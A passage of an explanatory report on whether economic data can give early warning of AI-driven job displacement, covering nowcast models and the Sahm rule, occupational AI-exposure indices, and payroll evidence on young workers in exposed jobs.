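The Chicago Fed's unemployment model has a similar weakness because it uses Google searches about unemployment. If people who lose their jobs start asking a chatbot for advice instead, those searches could fall while unemployment rises.

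### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm designed a rule that uses the unemployment rate to recognise recessions early. It takes the average rate over the last three months and subtracts the lowest such average of the previous 12 months. A result of 0.50 percentage points or more signals the start of a recession. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* shows the reading rising from 0.43 in June 2024 to 0.53 in July, but no recession followed.

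Unemployment rose from 3.4% in April 2023 to 4.3% in July 2024, but GDP grew at a 2.8% rate in the second quarter of 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) points out that the Sahm rule describes a historical pattern in a small number of recessions, and that no theory requires the pattern to continue.

Shortly before the signal, Sahm had told Fortune (2024) that the rule was probably overstating the weakness, because the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers. A larger supply can raise the unemployment rate even if nobody loses a job. If 6.4 million people are unemployed in a labour force of 160 million, the rate is 4.0%. If another million people start looking for work and have not yet found it, the rate rises to 4.6%, which is enough to trigger the rule if it stays there for three months.

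The signal was also marginal. Econbrowser calculated a reading of 0.49 when it used unemployment rates with more decimal places. Requiring a clearer breach would have avoided this false alarm, but it would also delay the warning in a real recession.

The rule could instead miss job losses from automation if displaced workers stop looking for jobs and drop out of the unemployment count. EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in November* (2026) reports that the indicator stood at 0.00 in mid-November 2026, based on unemployment data up to October. The November figures would not have raised it, because the unemployment rate fell even though employers cut jobs.

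### What kind of change would automation be?

Rapid automation would mainly change the relation between employment and output, because employment could fall while output rises, whereas both fell together in past recessions. Payroll growth would shift too, but volatility might not rise much if firms spread the job cuts over several years.

A hypothetical model might estimate output growth by adding 1.5 percentage points to employment growth, because output usually grows that much faster. If firms cut employment by 2% in a year while AI helps them raise output by 4%, the model will estimate that output fell by 0.5%. Its users would think the economy was in recession when production was growing rapidly. Real nowcasts also use data on spending and production, so their errors would probably be smaller.

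The New York Fed's model gives some indication of how much payrolls could affect a nowcast. Labour data accounted for between 14% and 19% of the movement in its reconstructed nowcast in 2014–16, 2017–19 and 2021–22, but 41.5% over 2014–22 as a whole, which includes 2020. Labour data therefore influenced the nowcast much more when employment changed sharply, which was appropriate in 2020 because output collapsed as well.

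GDP growth that beat the nowcast for a few quarters would be weak evidence of automation, even if payrolls also came in below expectations. In the first quarter of 2025, official growth beat GDPNow's final nowcast by 2.4 percentage points because of imports of gold bars and medicines. According to the Atlanta Fed, growth beat the nowcast again in the third quarter, by 0.8 points. It then fell 1.6 points short in the fourth.

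### How economists repaired the models

The New York Fed's redesign makes three main changes to the factor model. The first lets the usual size of shocks, σₜ, change over time:

ln σ²ₜ = ln σ²ₜ₋₁ + γυₜ

Here υₜ is a random shock, and γ determines how quickly volatility can change. After a run of large surprises, the model estimates a higher σₜ and reacts less to each new surprise of the same kind.

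The second change is an outlier term, s, which multiplies σₜ. It normally equals 1 but takes a value between 2 and 5 for occasional extreme observations. The model can then treat one extreme month as a one-off without implying that all later months will be equally volatile.

The third change adds a slowly drifting trend to GDP growth, so that the model can adjust if the economy's normal growth rate falls or rises.

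These repairs deal with jumps in volatility and with one kind of shift in level. They help much less when the relations between variables change, because the model's loadings stay constant over the whole sample. The bank re-estimates the loadings every quarter, but it now uses all data since 1985, while the old model used only the latest 15 years. In 2026, a year of new data is about 2% of the longer sample, compared with about 7% of a 15-year sample. The longer sample includes more recessions, but it makes the loadings slower to adjust to automation.

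The Atlanta Fed has made simpler repairs to GDPNow, documented in its *Adjustments for Gold Imports and Exports in Standard GDPNow Model* (2025). Since April 2022, many of the model's equations have included a separate term for each month from March to December 2020, which keeps those months from distorting the other coefficients. Since January 2023, the bank has also given recent quarters more weight when deciding how to combine the two types of forecast for most components of GDP.

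### The cost of ignoring outliers

Discounting extreme data does little harm to forecasts in ordinary times. Carriero and colleagues tested several models on monthly data from 1975 to 2017, and those with outlier terms forecast at least as well as a model with changing volatility alone. But the first months of a real break also look like outliers, so a model that discounts extreme data could miss the early signs of one.

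Until April 2020, GDPNow's factor model replaced any value more than ten interquartile ranges (the width of the middle half of the data) from the median of its series. This filter classified some figures for March 2020 as outliers, including new claims for unemployment benefits, which were among the earliest official signs of the economic collapse. The Atlanta Fed stopped replacing outliers on 30 April.

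The 2008 recession may be a slower example. In the New York Fed's reconstruction, the nowcast for the fourth quarter of 2008 was still rising in October, when it reached 2.7%. It ended at −2.6%. The largest contributor to the fall was changes in which data the model classified as outliers, which suggests the model had at first discounted some of the bad news. The government first estimated growth at −3.8% and later lowered the figure to −6.3%.

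A small example shows how long such a delay could last. Suppose a model uses the equation y = bx to predict output growth y from payroll growth x, both measured as differences from their averages. Past data suggest that b is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.25 (a variance ω² of 0.0625). The noise in y has a variance σ² of 1. After automation begins, payroll growth is 2 points below average every month and output growth is 2 points above average, so the new data imply that b is −1.

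Carriero and colleagues give a formula for this kind of update:

new b = (1 − κ) × old b + κ × (the value implied by the new data), where κ = ω² / (ω² + σ²/x²)

In the first month, σ²/x² is 0.25 and κ is 0.2, so the estimate of b falls from 1 to 0.6. After n such months, the new data have a total weight of n/(n + 4).

Suppose the model treats a month as an outlier and sets s to 3. The noise variance for that month rises from 1 to 9, so the month counts for only a ninth as much. The table shows the estimate of b when the model discounts no months, the first three months, and every month.

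| Months since automation began | No discounting | First three months discounted | Every month discounted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 7 | −0.27 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| 12 | −0.50 | −0.40 | 0.50 |

Without discounting, the model takes four months to stop treating weak payrolls as a sign of weak output. If it discounts the first three months, it doesn't stop until the seventh month. If it discounts every month, it takes three years to stop.

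A model might well continue to discount the data. The New York Fed's model estimates that a series has become noisier after repeated large surprises in that series alone. If AI reduced payrolls but did not affect most other series, the model could give employment less weight after months of falling employment. It would react more strongly if several related series changed together, because it would then attribute the surprises to a common factor.

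Discounting is still the better choice if the strange data last only a month. Without it, a temporary distortion like the gold shipments would move the model's b from 1 to 0.60 and make its next nowcasts worse. In the first month, nobody can tell from these numbers alone whether the change is temporary or lasting.

Economists could also let b itself drift over time by giving old data less weight. The model would then adjust to automation sooner, but its estimates would be noisier. If the months are independent, an average of 12 months of data has a standard error about 2.2 times that of an average of 60 months. The extra noise would produce more false alarms.

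A nowcasting team can reduce the problem by running its model both with and without discounting, much as the Atlanta Fed ran two versions of GDPNow in March and April 2025. In the example, the two estimates of b differ by 0.35 after one month. That gap gives the team a reason to investigate months before the official figures arrive, although it cannot show whether automation has begun.

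## How do AI-exposure indices choose which jobs to watch, and do they predict anything?

Researchers compare occupations to separate the effects of AI from other causes of weak employment. If AI is displacing workers, conditions should worsen first in jobs where AI can do much of the work. This would widen the exposure gap, the difference in an outcome such as unemployment between more and less AI-exposed occupations. Researchers sort occupations into these groups using an AI-exposure index, which scores how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, or how much of it people already use AI for.

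The comparison cancels out shocks that affect all jobs equally, but workers in exposed jobs differ from other workers in many ways. Using data from just before ChatGPT's release in 2022, the AI developer Anthropic compared the most exposed quarter of American workers with the 30% who had no exposure on its index. The exposed group earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. A slump confined to well-paid office work would therefore raise unemployment more among exposed workers, even if AI played no part. The pandemic had the opposite effect, raising unemployment much more among less exposed workers, who more often work in person.

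### How an index scores a job

Most indices start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes each occupation as a list of tasks. The scoring that most later work builds on comes from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Human experts and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. A task scores 1 if the language model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is a weighted average of its task scores:

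E = Σ wᵢβᵢ

Here βᵢ is the score of task i and wᵢ is the task's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks more weight than its supplementary ones, while later indices mostly weight tasks by estimated working time.

"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks done by about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks done by about 19%. It did not predict when this would happen, so its exposure scores can suggest which jobs to watch but cannot by themselves give early warning.

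Giving tasks that need additional software a score of 0.5 is a convention, and it has a large effect on the results. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts the Americans who work in occupations with an exposure above 0.5. The total is 36.2 million with the usual task score, 5.5 million if those tasks score 0, and 74.1 million if they score 1. Data can't settle which score is right, because the choice depends on how much weight to give software that nobody has built yet.

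### Observed exposure

In 2026 Anthropic published an index called observed exposure, which measures what people actually use AI for at work. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues scored it at 0.5 or more and it appears often enough in Claude's work-related traffic. Augmentative use gets half the weight of fully automated use.

Suppose a clerk spends 50% of the day entering data, 30% writing letters and 20% on the telephone. Claude's users have automated the data entry, they write the letters with its help, and they do not use it for the calls. The clerk's observed exposure is

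0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.65

If a language model alone could double the speed of the data entry and the letters but not the calls, the Eloundou score would be 0.80. If firms later automated the letters too, observed exposure would rise from 0.65 to 0.80 while the Eloundou score stayed the same. Observed exposure could therefore give some early warning, if such a rise comes before employers cut jobs. Even then, automated use only suggests that AI is replacing workers, since a firm may automate work it never paid anyone to do.

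So far, AI use is well below what the 2023 scores imply is possible. Language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed exposure there is 33%. Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%.

### The government's categories

In August 2026 BLS released its own classification, which sorts 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The classification combines five existing indices, according to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*. Three estimate what AI could do: the Eloundou scores, a similar index based on GPT-3.5's ratings, and a 2020 index by Felten, Raj and Seamans based on the abilities each job requires. The other two use records of what people ask Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do.

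BLS converted each index to percentile ranks, then calculated two medians for each occupation, one across the three indices of potential and one across the two indices of use. It then used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians. Three of the five indices are not independent of each other, because the GPT-3.5 index applies the Eloundou scoring method and Anthropic's index uses the Eloundou scores as a filter.

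BLS says its categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, and do not estimate how likely firms are to adopt AI or replace workers. The categories also do not distinguish automation from augmentation. Because they are based on ranks, they only compare occupations with each other. If AI became twice as useful in every job, no occupation would change category, so the categories cannot show whether exposure is rising overall.

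An occupation can be in the highest category even if BLS expects its employment to grow. TechInformed reports that 206 occupations are in this category, including customer service representatives and web developers. BLS projects that employment will fall by 5% for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4% for web developers by 2035.

### OpenAI's framework and the effect of demand

An exposure score doesn't account for customers buying more of a service when AI makes it cheaper. Richmond (2026) tries to include this effect in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report from OpenAI. Richmond starts from the Eloundou scores and also asks whether each occupation needs a human, for legal, personal or physical reasons, and how much demand would grow if the price fell.

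Employment can rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same exposure score, depending on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose AI reduces both the price of a service and the labour needed per unit by 10%. If customers respond by buying 15% more, employment rises by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.90 = 1.035). If they buy only 3% more, employment falls by 7.3% (1.03 × 0.90 = 0.927).

Richmond sorts American jobs into four groups. In the table, potential exposure is the share of working time spent on tasks that AI could speed up, and realised exposure is the part of that share that shows up in work-related ChatGPT conversations.

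| Group | Typical features | Share of jobs | Potential exposure | Realised exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher automation risk | Little need for a human; demand grows too little, or unclear | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% |
| Will reorganise | Strong need for a human; demand grows too little | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Grow with AI | Demand grows enough to offset the labour saved | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% |
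| Less immediate change | No clear pressure in the short term | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% |

The ChatGPT usage data offer little support for Richmond's distinction between growing and shrinking jobs, because realised exposure is almost as high in the jobs Richmond expects to grow as in those at risk of automation. Richmond cites the data as support for the framework because people use ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk group as for work in the group with less immediate change. That difference separates exposed jobs from unexposed ones, which the Eloundou scores already did.

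That distinction depends on demand estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, not on sales data. The model estimated how much more people would buy over two to three years if the price fell by 10%. Richmond acknowledges that these are rough approximations. For teachers, the model estimated that demand would rise by 0.3% to 0.45% for each 1% fall in price, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that Richmond cites found a rise of 0.72%.

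OpenAI has also applied the framework to the European Union, where a smaller share of people than in the United States work in occupations with higher automation potential.

### How far the indices agree

The table compares several indices across occupations, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement. The figures come from four sources. Mouchel and colleagues also built a new index with seven AI models as raters. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) is a study of working conditions, and *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) presents an index for the United Kingdom. The fourth source is *Who Uses AI?* by Yin and Ogut (2026).

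| Comparison | Correlation | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eloundou scores and the Felten index | 0.83 | *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* |
| Eloundou scores and the new seven-model index | 0.85 | Mouchel and colleagues |
| UK index and other indices for generative AI | 0.75 to 0.80 (ranks) | *Nine Raters, One Index* |
| Eloundou scores and observed exposure | 0.64 | Mouchel and colleagues |
| Indices based on Claude or Copilot use and workers' own reports of AI use | 0.41 at most (ranks) | Yin and Ogut |

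Indices of what language models could do agree fairly well with one another, probably in part because office work is easy to tell apart from manual work. Mouchel and colleagues looked only at tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had scored at 0.5 or 1, and tested how well those scores identified the tasks people use Claude for. Given one task that people use Claude for and one that they don't, the Eloundou scores ranked the first higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The new models did so 64% to 67% of the time.

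Indices agree less when they cover different technologies. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares five measures, some of which predate ChatGPT, and finds that they identify substantially different occupations as exposed. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds that the jobs most exposed to robots are largely those least exposed to language models. A warning system based only on a language-model index would therefore miss a wave of warehouse automation.

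Even closely correlated indices can disagree about individual jobs. Court reporters score 0.96 on the Eloundou scale but 0.21 on the version of the new index that Mouchel and colleagues calibrated with Claude usage data. Paralegals score 0.53 on the first and 0.86 on the second. Someone tracking a handful of occupations could therefore choose quite different ones depending on the index.

### Scores age, and updating them is hard

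The Eloundou scores are 2023 ratings by experts and GPT-4 of what language models could do. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that researchers and policy analysts still use them, although the best models have improved a lot since. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that such scores quickly lose validity and need regular rechecking.

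Repeating the exercise with newer models does not solve the problem, because the models disagree. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) gave three recent models the same tasks and scoring rules. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57%. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk*, an IZA World of Labor article by one of the same researchers, reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across four models, including GPT-4. The choice of model also changed the estimated effect of exposure on employment. In county data, the effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, and positive but insignificant with another's.

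Average exposure can fall while AI improves. The seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used had up-to-date scoring rules and recent articles about AI, yet their average task score was 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the 2023 scores. Most of them rated more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had, but they gave much less credit for software that did not exist yet. Year-to-year changes in average exposure are therefore weak evidence about AI's progress unless the scoring rules and raters stay the same.

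Observed exposure goes out of date more slowly because Anthropic can update the usage data. But its filter still relies on the 2023 scores, so a task that scored 0 then cannot count, however often people now automate it. Such tasks made up only 3% of Claude use in Anthropic's data, but if models began to take over work that seemed impossible in 2023, the index would miss the kind of change that an early warning should detect.

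### One company's users

Claude's users are unrepresentative of the workforce. Yin and Ogut report that computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American jobs, but their tasks make up 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise use. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs but account for 0.7% of conversations. An occupation may score low only because its workers use another company's AI, or specialised software that Anthropic cannot see.

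The mix of users also changes over time. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quartile of the exposure ranking based on Claude conversations. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this to changes in who uses Claude and for what, especially after Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code. A new product could therefore raise an occupation's score and cause a false alarm without any new substitution in the wider economy.

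Yin and Ogut tried to correct for this by adjusting each occupation's score for its share of American employment. The raw ranking has statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries near the top. After the correction, the top occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, partly because the method favours large occupations by construction. Their results may also overstate the problem for the published index. Yin and Ogut describe the index as weighted by shares of conversations, but Anthropic says it uses the amount of traffic only to decide whether a task counts.

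### What the indices have predicted

Anthropic compared observed exposure with official projections of employment growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 percentage points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower. This is a small difference. For computer programmers, with 75% exposure, it implies growth 4.5 points lower over the whole decade than for an occupation with none. The Eloundou scores alone showed no such relation to projected growth.

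The user mix also affects the relation between exposure and projected growth. When Yin and Ogut corrected for it, the relation fell from 0.70 points of projected growth per standard deviation of exposure to 0.38. A standard deviation here measures how much occupations typically differ in exposure.

A projection is also a poor substitute for an outcome. BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports that the agency was right 78% of the time about whether an occupation would grow or shrink from 2006 to 2016. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says the agency assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, an assumption that rapid automation would violate. The agency also uses estimates of AI exposure to choose which occupations to research in depth, so the indices and the projections may agree partly because they share sources.

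Results for actual unemployment are mixed. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2023) used state unemployment insurance records for 2010 to 2020 and found that a combination of several indices predicted unemployment, though no single index did. According to Lund and colleagues, the combination explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations. They say it included the Eloundou scores, but GPT-4 did not exist during the study period. Anything those scores contributed must therefore reflect other features of the jobs, so the result is not evidence that the combination can detect displacement by language models.

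For more recent years, the results depend on the index. In Richmond's data, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three exposed groups between early 2024 and early 2026, and by 0.6 points in the group with less immediate change. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But Lund and colleagues report that employment had fallen by early 2025 in occupations that are highly exposed on Dominski and Lee's index, which rates newer models.

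### The jobs that were supposed to move abroad

An older index correctly identified which jobs employers could technically move abroad. In 2007 the economist Alan Blinder scored hundreds of occupations from 0 to 100 on how easily they could be moved, based on whether the work had to happen in a particular place and whether its quality would suffer at a distance. He estimated that between 22% and 29% of American jobs were at high risk.

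Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared the scores with job growth over the following decade in 414 occupations and found no relation. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a news report on the 26 occupations in Blinder's highest category for which Ozimek had data. Employment had grown in 15 and fallen in 11, and together they had lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. Data entry had shrunk, as Blinder expected, but the number of actuaries had grown.

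The scores did predict where remote work would grow, as the share of people working from home rose most in the occupations that Blinder had rated easiest to move abroad. Ozimek's report also uses data from Upwork, a marketplace for remote work with an interest in this conclusion, but its comparisons of job growth and home working use Census Bureau data. Blinder had identified work that people could do remotely, and employers mostly used that possibility to let Americans work from home.

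The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran a similar check on occupations that books and articles had named as vulnerable to robots and AI. It found little sign that job losses had accelerated in those occupations. But the check used employment data only through 2018, before language models could do much office work.

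## Do payroll and hiring records of young workers show displacement early?

The best-known evidence that AI may already be displacing people comes from the payrolls of workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and AI exposure. They published the first version in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data through June 2026. The title compares young workers to the canaries that gave miners early warning of gas.

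Displacement may show up first among young workers because they depend on new positions, and hiring tends to weaken before layoffs rise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also suggest that AI most easily replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers rely more on what they have learned through practice. But a hiring slowdown hurts young workers first whatever its cause, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

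### How the study measures the gap

The study covers firms that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026, which together employ between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. ADP matches job titles to occupations, and the researchers divide the occupations into fifths by their exposure scores from "GPTs are GPTs". For each of six age groups, they compare employment in each fifth with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. About 30% of the sample has no job title, so they fill in the occupation from the same worker's other months where they can.

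By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and risen by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure is how far exposed jobs are below where they would be if they had kept pace:

gap = 1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

Only part of this gap comes from shrinking employment in exposed jobs. If employment in the less exposed jobs had stayed flat, the gap would be 11%. A hiring boom in home care could therefore widen the gap without any displacement of office workers.

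Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. The decline among young workers came from weaker hiring. Fewer of them left or lost their jobs than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in unexposed ones. Base pay hardly diverged.

The researchers also compared occupations by how much of their Claude use was automated and how much was collaborative. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in automated use, but had no clear relation to collaborative use. This supports AI as an explanation, since a general slump in office work would not obviously depend on whether workers' AI use was automated or collaborative.

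### How the estimate moved

Earlier versions of the study emphasised a different estimate, which adjusts for shocks to each firm. In simplified form, the model is

E[n] = exp(α + β + γ)

Here n is the number of young workers a firm employs in one exposure group in one month. The term α is the firm's usual staffing of that group, and β captures anything that affects all the firm's young workers equally that month, such as a hiring freeze. The term γ is the remaining change, common to that exposure group across all firms. The adjustment removes the effect of a firm's hiring freeze, but it cannot remove a shock to an occupation across all firms, such as falling demand for software.

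| Data through | Simple gap, two most exposed fifths | Firm-adjusted gap, most exposed fifth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 15% | 13% |
| September 2025 | – | 16% |
| June 2026 | 19% | 5% to 7%, depending on which firms qualify |

The last of the three headline figures (13%, 16% and 19%) uses a different measure from the first two, so they don't show a single trend. The simple gap grew from 15% to 19%. The firm-adjusted gap shrank by more than half after the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones. Under the original rules for including firms, that gap is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.26). By contrast, the firm-adjusted decline for the second most exposed fifth went from 10% in the first version to about 12%.

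Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simple gap because it requires no modelling choices. This makes it easier to reproduce, but it does not adjust for any differences between the firms that employ exposed and unexposed workers. The size of the revision is worrying for a warning system because better data processing weakened the estimate that was meant to rule out other explanations.

### The monthly dashboard

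Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and ADP have turned the study into a monthly indicator, the Canaries Dashboard. Its launch sample covers 25,000 firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation in November 2022 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *AI Economic Indicators*, 2026). The sample includes only firms with five years of continuous records. This excludes start-ups, firms that closed and firms that changed payroll provider, so the dashboard would miss jobs that move from old firms to new ones.

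The Stanford Digital Economy Lab released the June data for its *Canaries Dashboard* (2026) on 22 July 2026, after the official jobs report for June. The dashboard's advantage is detail, since it tracks more than 730 occupations by age.

The table combines the lab's averages since ChatGPT's release with two monthly updates by ADP's chief economist, Richardson, in *Canaries Dashboard*.

| Change in employment | Ages 22–25, most exposed | Ages 22–25, least exposed | All ages, most exposed | All ages, least exposed |
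| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average per year, November 2022 to April 2026 | −3.8% | +2.0% | +1.1% | +2.0% |
| Year to June 2026 | −4.3% | Flat | −0.2% | +0.6% |
| Year to July 2026 | −3.0% | Flat | +0.1% | +1.1% |

These figures don't show displacement accelerating. The exposure gap among 22- to 25-year-olds grew by an average of 5.8 percentage points a year after ChatGPT's release, but by 3.0 points in the year to July 2026. The slowdown came mostly from less exposed jobs, where employment of young workers stopped growing.

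The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's newest update, published on 21 October 2026, breaks down the past year's change in employment by sex. Employment of young women fell by 5.4% in the most exposed jobs and by 3.6% in the least exposed. Employment of young men fell by 3.1% in the most exposed jobs but rose by 1.1% in the least exposed. Weak hiring of young women has therefore spread to jobs that language models can barely do, which points to causes other than AI.

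The monthly readings are also noisy. The annual decline for young workers in exposed jobs shrank from 4.3% in June to 3.0% in July for no obvious reason. The comparison group, the least exposed fifth of occupations, is also small. It contains only 6.4% of the sample's workers because the fifths have equal numbers of occupations, not workers. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of the sample. If they are spread across occupations like everyone else, the least exposed fifth contains only about 20,000 of them.

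### Interest rates and slow hiring

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two Google economists, point out that almost half the decline that the 2025 study found had already happened by June 2023. Few firms could have reorganised work around ChatGPT in the seven months since its release. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), the two economists consider the rise in interest rates the most plausible explanation and do not think the data are an early warning of displacement.

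Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little AI exposure. Controlling for this sensitivity leaves the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth at about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. But their measure of sensitivity is based on interest-rate changes before 2020, mostly reflects goods-producing industries, and does not distinguish young workers from older ones. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening after rates peaked.

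*Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) concedes part of the point about timing. It reports that the firm-adjusted decline became significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused at least some of the earlier fall. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau study by Tucker, reaches a similar conclusion using government records. It found a 12.4% decline for 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy, according to Meng and Chen's *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026).

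Slow hiring could also outlast high interest rates. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which young people struggle to get started. Such a market may hurt hiring more in AI-exposed jobs because they more often require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later.

For example, suppose two occupations each employ 100 people aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 every year. In the first occupation, which requires a degree, all 25 replacements are new hires. In the second, half the replacements are existing staff who turn 22. If hiring in both occupations falls by 20% for reasons unrelated to AI, employment in this age group falls within a year by 5% in the first and 2.5% in the second.

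Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this mechanism but doubt that it explains the whole gap. They find a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

### Remote work and education

Remote work is another possible explanation, because many jobs exposed to AI can be done from home, where juniors may be harder to train. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) uses online professional profiles and job advertisements. It finds that the share of juniors among new hires fell in exposed jobs, but that the link with AI disappears after accounting for remote work.

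Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same equation on ADP's payroll records and got the opposite result. The junior share of hires was 1.1 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2019 for each standard deviation of AI exposure. Adding remote work to the equation increased the difference to 1.5 points. They define juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use the seniority of the role, which may explain some of the disagreement. ADP's records show actual employment, but only at its clients, so this result does not rule out remote work as a cause elsewhere.

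Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result much more, halving the 18-point decline to 9 points. In the sample of firms followed since 2021, the decline shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant. One possible reason is that the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. Another is that AI is good at the kind of work people learn at university, in which case the control removes part of AI's own effect. The data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

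Some evidence counts against explanations that apply only to graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski and Lee, 2025) ranks occupations by how much their exposure to AI has grown as models have improved. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% in the top quarter of occupations and rose by 3% in the bottom quarter. Among those without a bachelor's degree, the number in the top quarter fell by about 15%.

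### Do firms that use AI hire fewer young people?

If AI is responsible, the decline should be larger in firms that use it. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found this pattern in American résumés and job advertisements. They classified firms as AI adopters based on their advertisements. Junior employment at the adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment hardly changed. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports that the adopters began to reduce early-career hiring in 2023, and puts the reduction at 22%.

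Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but the changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the employer encouraged AI use, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. This seriously challenges the AI explanation because it suggests that the age pattern can arise without AI.

Both results depend on how well the researchers measured AI adoption. Danish employees may use chatbots that their employer has never promoted, and a firm that has not adopted AI may stop hiring because it expects to adopt it soon or is losing customers to a rival that already uses it. These effects would make the difference between adopters and non-adopters look too small. The American result could instead be too large, because firms that chose to adopt AI early may also have over-hired during the pandemic.

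*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) cites another American study that associates adoption of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, with more hiring of entry-level software engineers. It also cites French evidence that firms hired fewer young people into exposed permanent jobs and ended fewer of their contracts, which resembles the hiring slowdown in ADP's data.

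ADP's records are anonymous, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot identify which firms use AI. They compared states instead. The sharpest fall, about 19% for young workers in the most exposed jobs, was in the states with the most Claude use per worker. Comparing states gives weaker evidence than comparing firms would, because states with many Claude users probably also have many technology companies.

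### The same pattern in two recessions

A similar gap opened after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, long before chatbots. Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, a Census Bureau series based on employers' records. They calculated

R = (log Yₑ − log Yₙ) − (log Oₑ − log Oₙ)

where Y is the employment of 22- to 24-year-olds and O that of 35- to 44-year-olds. The subscript e stands for the most exposed fifth of industries and n for the rest. A fall in R means that young workers lost more ground in exposed industries than older workers did. The table converts the changes into percentages. The recent period runs from 2021–22 to the end of 2025, and all three columns cover the same 21 states.

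| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, exposed industries | −10.2% | −22.8% | −13.3% |
| Young, other industries | +6.4% | −8.6% | +8.5% |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.6% | −7.4% | +2.3% |
| Older, other industries | −6.3% | −9.6% | +7.1% |
| Relative loss of young workers in exposed industries | −15.5% | −17.6% | −16.3% |

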